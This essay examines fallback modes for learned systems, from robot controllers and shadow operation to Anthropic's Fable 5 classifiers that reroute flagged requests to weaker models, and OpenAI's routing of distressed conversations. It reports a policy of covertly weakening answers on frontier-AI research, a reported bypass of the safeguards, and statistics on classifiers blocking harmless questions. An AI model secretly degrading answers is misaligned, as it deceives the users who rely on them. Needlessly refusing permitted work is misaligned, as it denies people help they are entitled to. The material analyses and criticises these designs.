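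Requiring a minimum time in each mode can also help prove that a machine is stable. Rapid switching between two controllers can make the machine unstable even if either controller alone would keep it stable. Jäger and colleagues explain that a minimum time between switches lets the disturbance from one switch die away before the next.

Designers could avoid abrupt switches by blending the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger increases. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands may then cancel each other out. For example, if one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

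### Why a quiet monitor is weak evidence

A monitor may stop raising alarms in conservative mode because the learned component has little opportunity to fail. If the component is switched off, a monitor of its internal activity has nothing to measure. A monitor of the robot's movements now measures how well the fallback drives.

An hour without failures in conservative mode can be weak evidence that a fault has gone, because the agent makes fewer changes. The hypothetical agent that manages a company's servers normally makes 60 changes an hour. Suppose a fault makes 5 percent of them fail their health checks, and the resulting three failures an hour put the agent into conservative mode, where it proposes only six security patches an hour. Even if the fault remains, there is a 0.95⁶, or 74 percent, chance that all six pass. Suppose also that a healthy agent's changes fail 0.5 percent of the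 time, and that the engineers initially think the fault is as likely to have gone as to remain. An hour without failures should then raise their confidence that it has gone only from 50 to 57 percent. The evidence is weaker still if the engineer who approves the patches rejects the bad ones.

Shadow operation provides more evidence. The learned component runs on live inputs, but the system only records its outputs and compares them with a trusted result. The server agent could keep proposing all 60 changes an hour while a conventional program tries them on a copy of the servers. If the fault remained, the chance of an hour without failures would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. Such an hour would raise the engineers' confidence that the fault is gone to 94 percent.

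Showing that failures are very rare takes much longer. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 change in 1,000 fails, the engineers need about 3,000 changes in a row without a failure, which takes 50 hours. The delivery robot's camera produces 3,000 images in five minutes, but successive images are so similar that they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

The robot also needs a trusted result to compare with the network's output, and its ultrasonic sensor can supply part of one. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot takes 8 seconds to get from 5 metres to 1 metre from a stationary object. When the sensor detects the object, the robot can look up whether the network had reported a pedestrian there. A person still has to check whether the object was a pedestrian, and the test leaves out people who were never in the robot's path.

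Shadow operation can't reveal every fault. A steering network might make a small error in each command that would gradually take the robot off the pavement, but the fallback keeps the robot on course during shadow operation, so the errors never build up. Shadow operation also uses processor time, which may be unavailable if an overload caused the switch.

Designers need more evidence before returning to normal mode when a premature return could do more harm. A robot with a sound Simplex system stays recoverable, so returning too early only leads to another switch. The system can hand back control as soon as the robot has recovered. The server agent has no such protection once it can delete files. The company could restore its permissions in stages, starting with restarts, which do little harm if unnecessary, and allowing deletions only after a long period of shadow operation.

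## Language models that hand flagged requests to a weaker model

Claude Fable 5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, has a conservative mode. Separate AI systems called classifiers check each request for signs of misuse. If they find any, an older, weaker model from Anthropic's Opus series usually answers instead.

Anthropic launched the same underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable 5, while only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5, which lacks some of the safeguards. In April the company had restricted its first model of this class to selected partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. The classifiers and the fallback made it possible to release Fable 5 to the public.

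### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four triggers: offensive cybersecurity, biology that could serve good or harmful ends, attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model, and some work on building frontier language models. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a web page can trigger the switch as well as the user's own words. In Anthropic's apps, the switch works as follows:

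1. The classifiers block the request to Fable.
2. The system reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.
3. A notice tells the user about the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
4. Opus answers the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back to Fable.
5. If the user does switch back, the system may fall back again, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation.

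The fourth step makes this a mode change, not just the refusal of a single output. Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

Opus has safeguards too, so it may also block the request, and the user then has to edit the message to get an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hand some risky requests to a weaker model and block others outright.

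Software that calls Fable through Anthropic's programming interface gets no fallback by default. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the system blocks a flagged request and returns a category that explains why. Developers can write their own fallback or opt in to Anthropic's. This default lets them control which model does the work, but a program that doesn't handle blocks may stop partway through a task. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small unsigned test, warns that one such error can halt a whole session of cooperating agents.

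The classifiers can also block an answer after Fable has started writing it. By then, the user may have read the first part, and falling back to the weaker model doesn't undo that.

The rules above also apply to Fable 5.1, released in September. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Fable 5.2, released in November, handles refusals as Fable 5.1 does and uses the same categories.

### An assumption about the user's purpose

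Fable's classifiers flag requests for which a capable answer might be harmful, whereas most monitors for learned components detect conditions in which the component performs badly. The typical-case assumption here is that the user's purpose is harmless, which can be false even when the model is working correctly.

Developers therefore need evidence that the fallback model can't give an attacker much help, just as they need evidence that a robot's fallback can brake. The system card reports that Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing code to exploit software flaws, while Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Anthropic has to repeat this comparison whenever it changes the fallback, as it did when it replaced Opus 4.8 with the stronger Opus 5 for biology.

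A second difference is that the text of a request may not reveal its purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A researcher and a poisoner could ask the same question about such a toxin. If 1 in 100,000 people who asked it intended harm, a classifier that understood the question perfectly would still have to treat all 100,000 alike.

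Evidence about the person can help separate honest users from malicious ones. If a vetting process approved 90 percent of the honest users and 1 percent of the malicious ones, only about 1 approved user in 9 million would intend harm. Anthropic has vetting programmes for cybersecurity and biology that give approved users looser safeguards.

The third difference is in how much harm the two kinds of error do. Suppose one missed request for help with a weapon does as much harm as a million needless fallbacks. The system should then fall back whenever the chance of misuse is above 1 in a million, and nearly all its alarms will be false even when it works as intended. Anthropic follows this logic. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block although they are probably harmless, and says the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than in any earlier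 launch. The weak point of this logic is that nobody can measure the true ratio of harms, assumed here to be a million to one.

Finally, unlike fog, some users try to get past the monitor, so a miss rate measured on ordinary requests may be far too low for requests from determined attackers. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and restored Fable on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. (Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could produce the same results.) The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

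### How often the switch happens

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. Outside evaluators often found much higher rates, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects several of them.

| Who measured | What they measured | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All sessions around the launch | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a set of ten tests | About 8% |
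| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Unsigned test | 120 academic questions | 36% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

These results don't contradict each other, because the evaluators asked about different subjects. The unsigned test was designed to include many questions near the boundary. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of 15 on virology. They blocked none of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, though with so few questions, the true block rate in those three subjects could still be as high as 6 percent. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

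Even a low rate of needless fallbacks per request can be a serious nuisance in long tasks. If each step of an agent's task had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a needless fallback, the chance of at least one would be 0.5 percent for a task of 5 steps and 18 percent for a task of 200.

Anthropic's figure includes every switch, justified or not, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The company admitted that the launch settings would flag harmless requests, and *It blocked us at 'hello'* (Claburn, 2026) reported user complaints about this.

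In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define dangerous biology, retrained the classifier and found in tests that biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. If the requests it now lets through are harmless, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Kelly quotes Anthropic as expecting about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session with Fable 5.1.

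A fallback serves honest users much better than a refusal. On a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and at 55.6 percent when refusals counted as failures. So on nearly 38 of every 100 questions, Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly.

The loss is larger on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8 percent on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6 percent on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus. The two groups contained different tasks, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the switch lowers the pass rate.

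### The limits that users could not see

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it treated requests about building frontier language models differently from the other three categories. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Fable would still answer these requests, but the system would make its answers less useful without telling the user. The system might alter the user's prompt, adjust the network's internal activity, or apply a small amount of extra training to change the model's behaviour.

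Some accounts confuse this with the ordinary fallback. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026) describes a silent switch to Opus 4.8. According to the original system card, however, these requests would not go to a different model, and the safeguards in the other categories would be visible.

Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers build powerful AI systems that might lack adequate safeguards. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it hid the limits because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives.

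The critics mainly objected that users could not tell when they were receiving worse answers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports protests from open-model researchers, policy experts and people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling".

The objection is strong because a deliberately weakened answer looks like an honest mistake. The Air France pilots got a message that their aircraft had changed mode, but a user who gets a weakened answer receives no such notice. An engineer who asks why a training run keeps failing, for example, may spend three days testing a plausible but poor suggestion. If the model had visibly refused, the engineer could have consulted another model or a colleague within a minute.

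Hidden limits also make false positives hard to correct. Anthropic asks users to report requests that its visible safeguards have blocked by mistake, and uses the reports to narrow the classifiers, but users can't report a mistake they don't know about. The company could still have checked a sample of flagged requests itself, but it would have lost the independent evidence that users' reports provide.

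Within about two days of the launch, Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and changed the safeguard so that flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus. The system card's list of changes records the revision on 11 June. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives as a result.

That drawback may have been small. Anthropic's help article lists frontier model development among the three categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, though it gives no figures. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, the company also charges for requests in those categories that it blocks before any output. The charge makes probing more expensive without hiding anything, but honest users also pay when the classifier is wrong.

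The reversal did not settle whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would concentrate power. *Behold Mythos!* compares the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

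### How much traffic the hidden limits affected

At launch, Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of requests, and that most of these would come from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The other launch figure, under 5 percent of sessions, refers to the visible fallbacks.

A small share of all traffic could still be a large share of one organisation's work. The limits would have weakened about 30 percent of the affected organisations' answers if those organisations sent 0.1 percent of all requests, but about 1 percent if they sent 3 percent. Anthropic's estimates are compatible with both cases, so they show that the policy would have had little effect on most customers, but not how badly it would have affected AI researchers.

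### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has used a similar switch for a different purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen another model. OpenAI expected reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, to follow safety guidelines more consistently than fast chat models.

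This fallback was slower but not weaker. The design resembles a cascade of "I don't know" classifiers, because the assumption that failed was that a quick answer would be good enough. A false alarm made the user wait longer and perhaps changed the tone, whereas in Fable it moves the user to a less capable model.

The delay was largely temporary. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an updated version of its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. OpenAI began sending them to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected automatic routing or a model without reasoning. The main remaining drawback was that users lost the model they had chosen. Many had complained about this in September, especially those attached to the older GPT-4o.

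| | Fable 5 since June 2026 | ChatGPT in autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs of misuse in anything the model reads | Signs of distress in the conversation |
| Protocol | Block the request, then rerun it on Opus or pause | Send the message to a model better suited to it |
| What the user loses | Fable's extra ability | The chosen model and, at first, some time |
| Visibility | A notice and a label at every switch | ChatGPT names the model if the user asks |
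| Return | The user switches back | Automatic, since routing is decided message by message |

Fable's trigger is harder to get right than a trigger for distress. Distress often shows in what a person writes, although some people hide it, while a request for dangerous knowledge may look exactly like a legitimate one. Fable's misses and false alarms also do more harm, because a miss could help someone build a weapon and a false alarm takes away the ability the user came for.

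Fable's notices are better than ChatGPT's practice of identifying the model only when asked, since a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask. OpenAI may have had a good reason for discretion, because a message saying the system had detected distress could upset an already vulnerable user. But a plain label with the model's name would have told the user about the switch without commenting on their state of mind.

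Even Fable's visible switches can be hard to trace in automated work. Claude Code recorded them in a separate log rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done each task. A label next to the output would be safer, because people often copy an answer without its log.

Each design might do better if its rule for returning to the ordinary model were closer to the other's. A switch triggered by distress should last for more than one message, because distress tends to persist. Suppose a person in crisis sends ten messages, and the detector recognises distress in each with an independent probability of 90 percent. With message-by-message routing, the chance that the safer model answers all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If the first detection switched the rest of the conversation, the chance that the ordinary model would answer more than one message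 would be 1 percent.

A lasting switch is harder to justify for Fable. If a search result triggers a false alarm on the fifth message of fifty, Opus also answers the remaining 45 unless the user intervenes. The classifiers check every new request anyway, so returning to Fable early risks little beyond another fallback. The system could offer to switch back when the user changes the subject. It could also leave the flagged material out of what Fable reads next, since the same search result could otherwise trigger the classifiers again and the conversation would switch back and forth between the two models.
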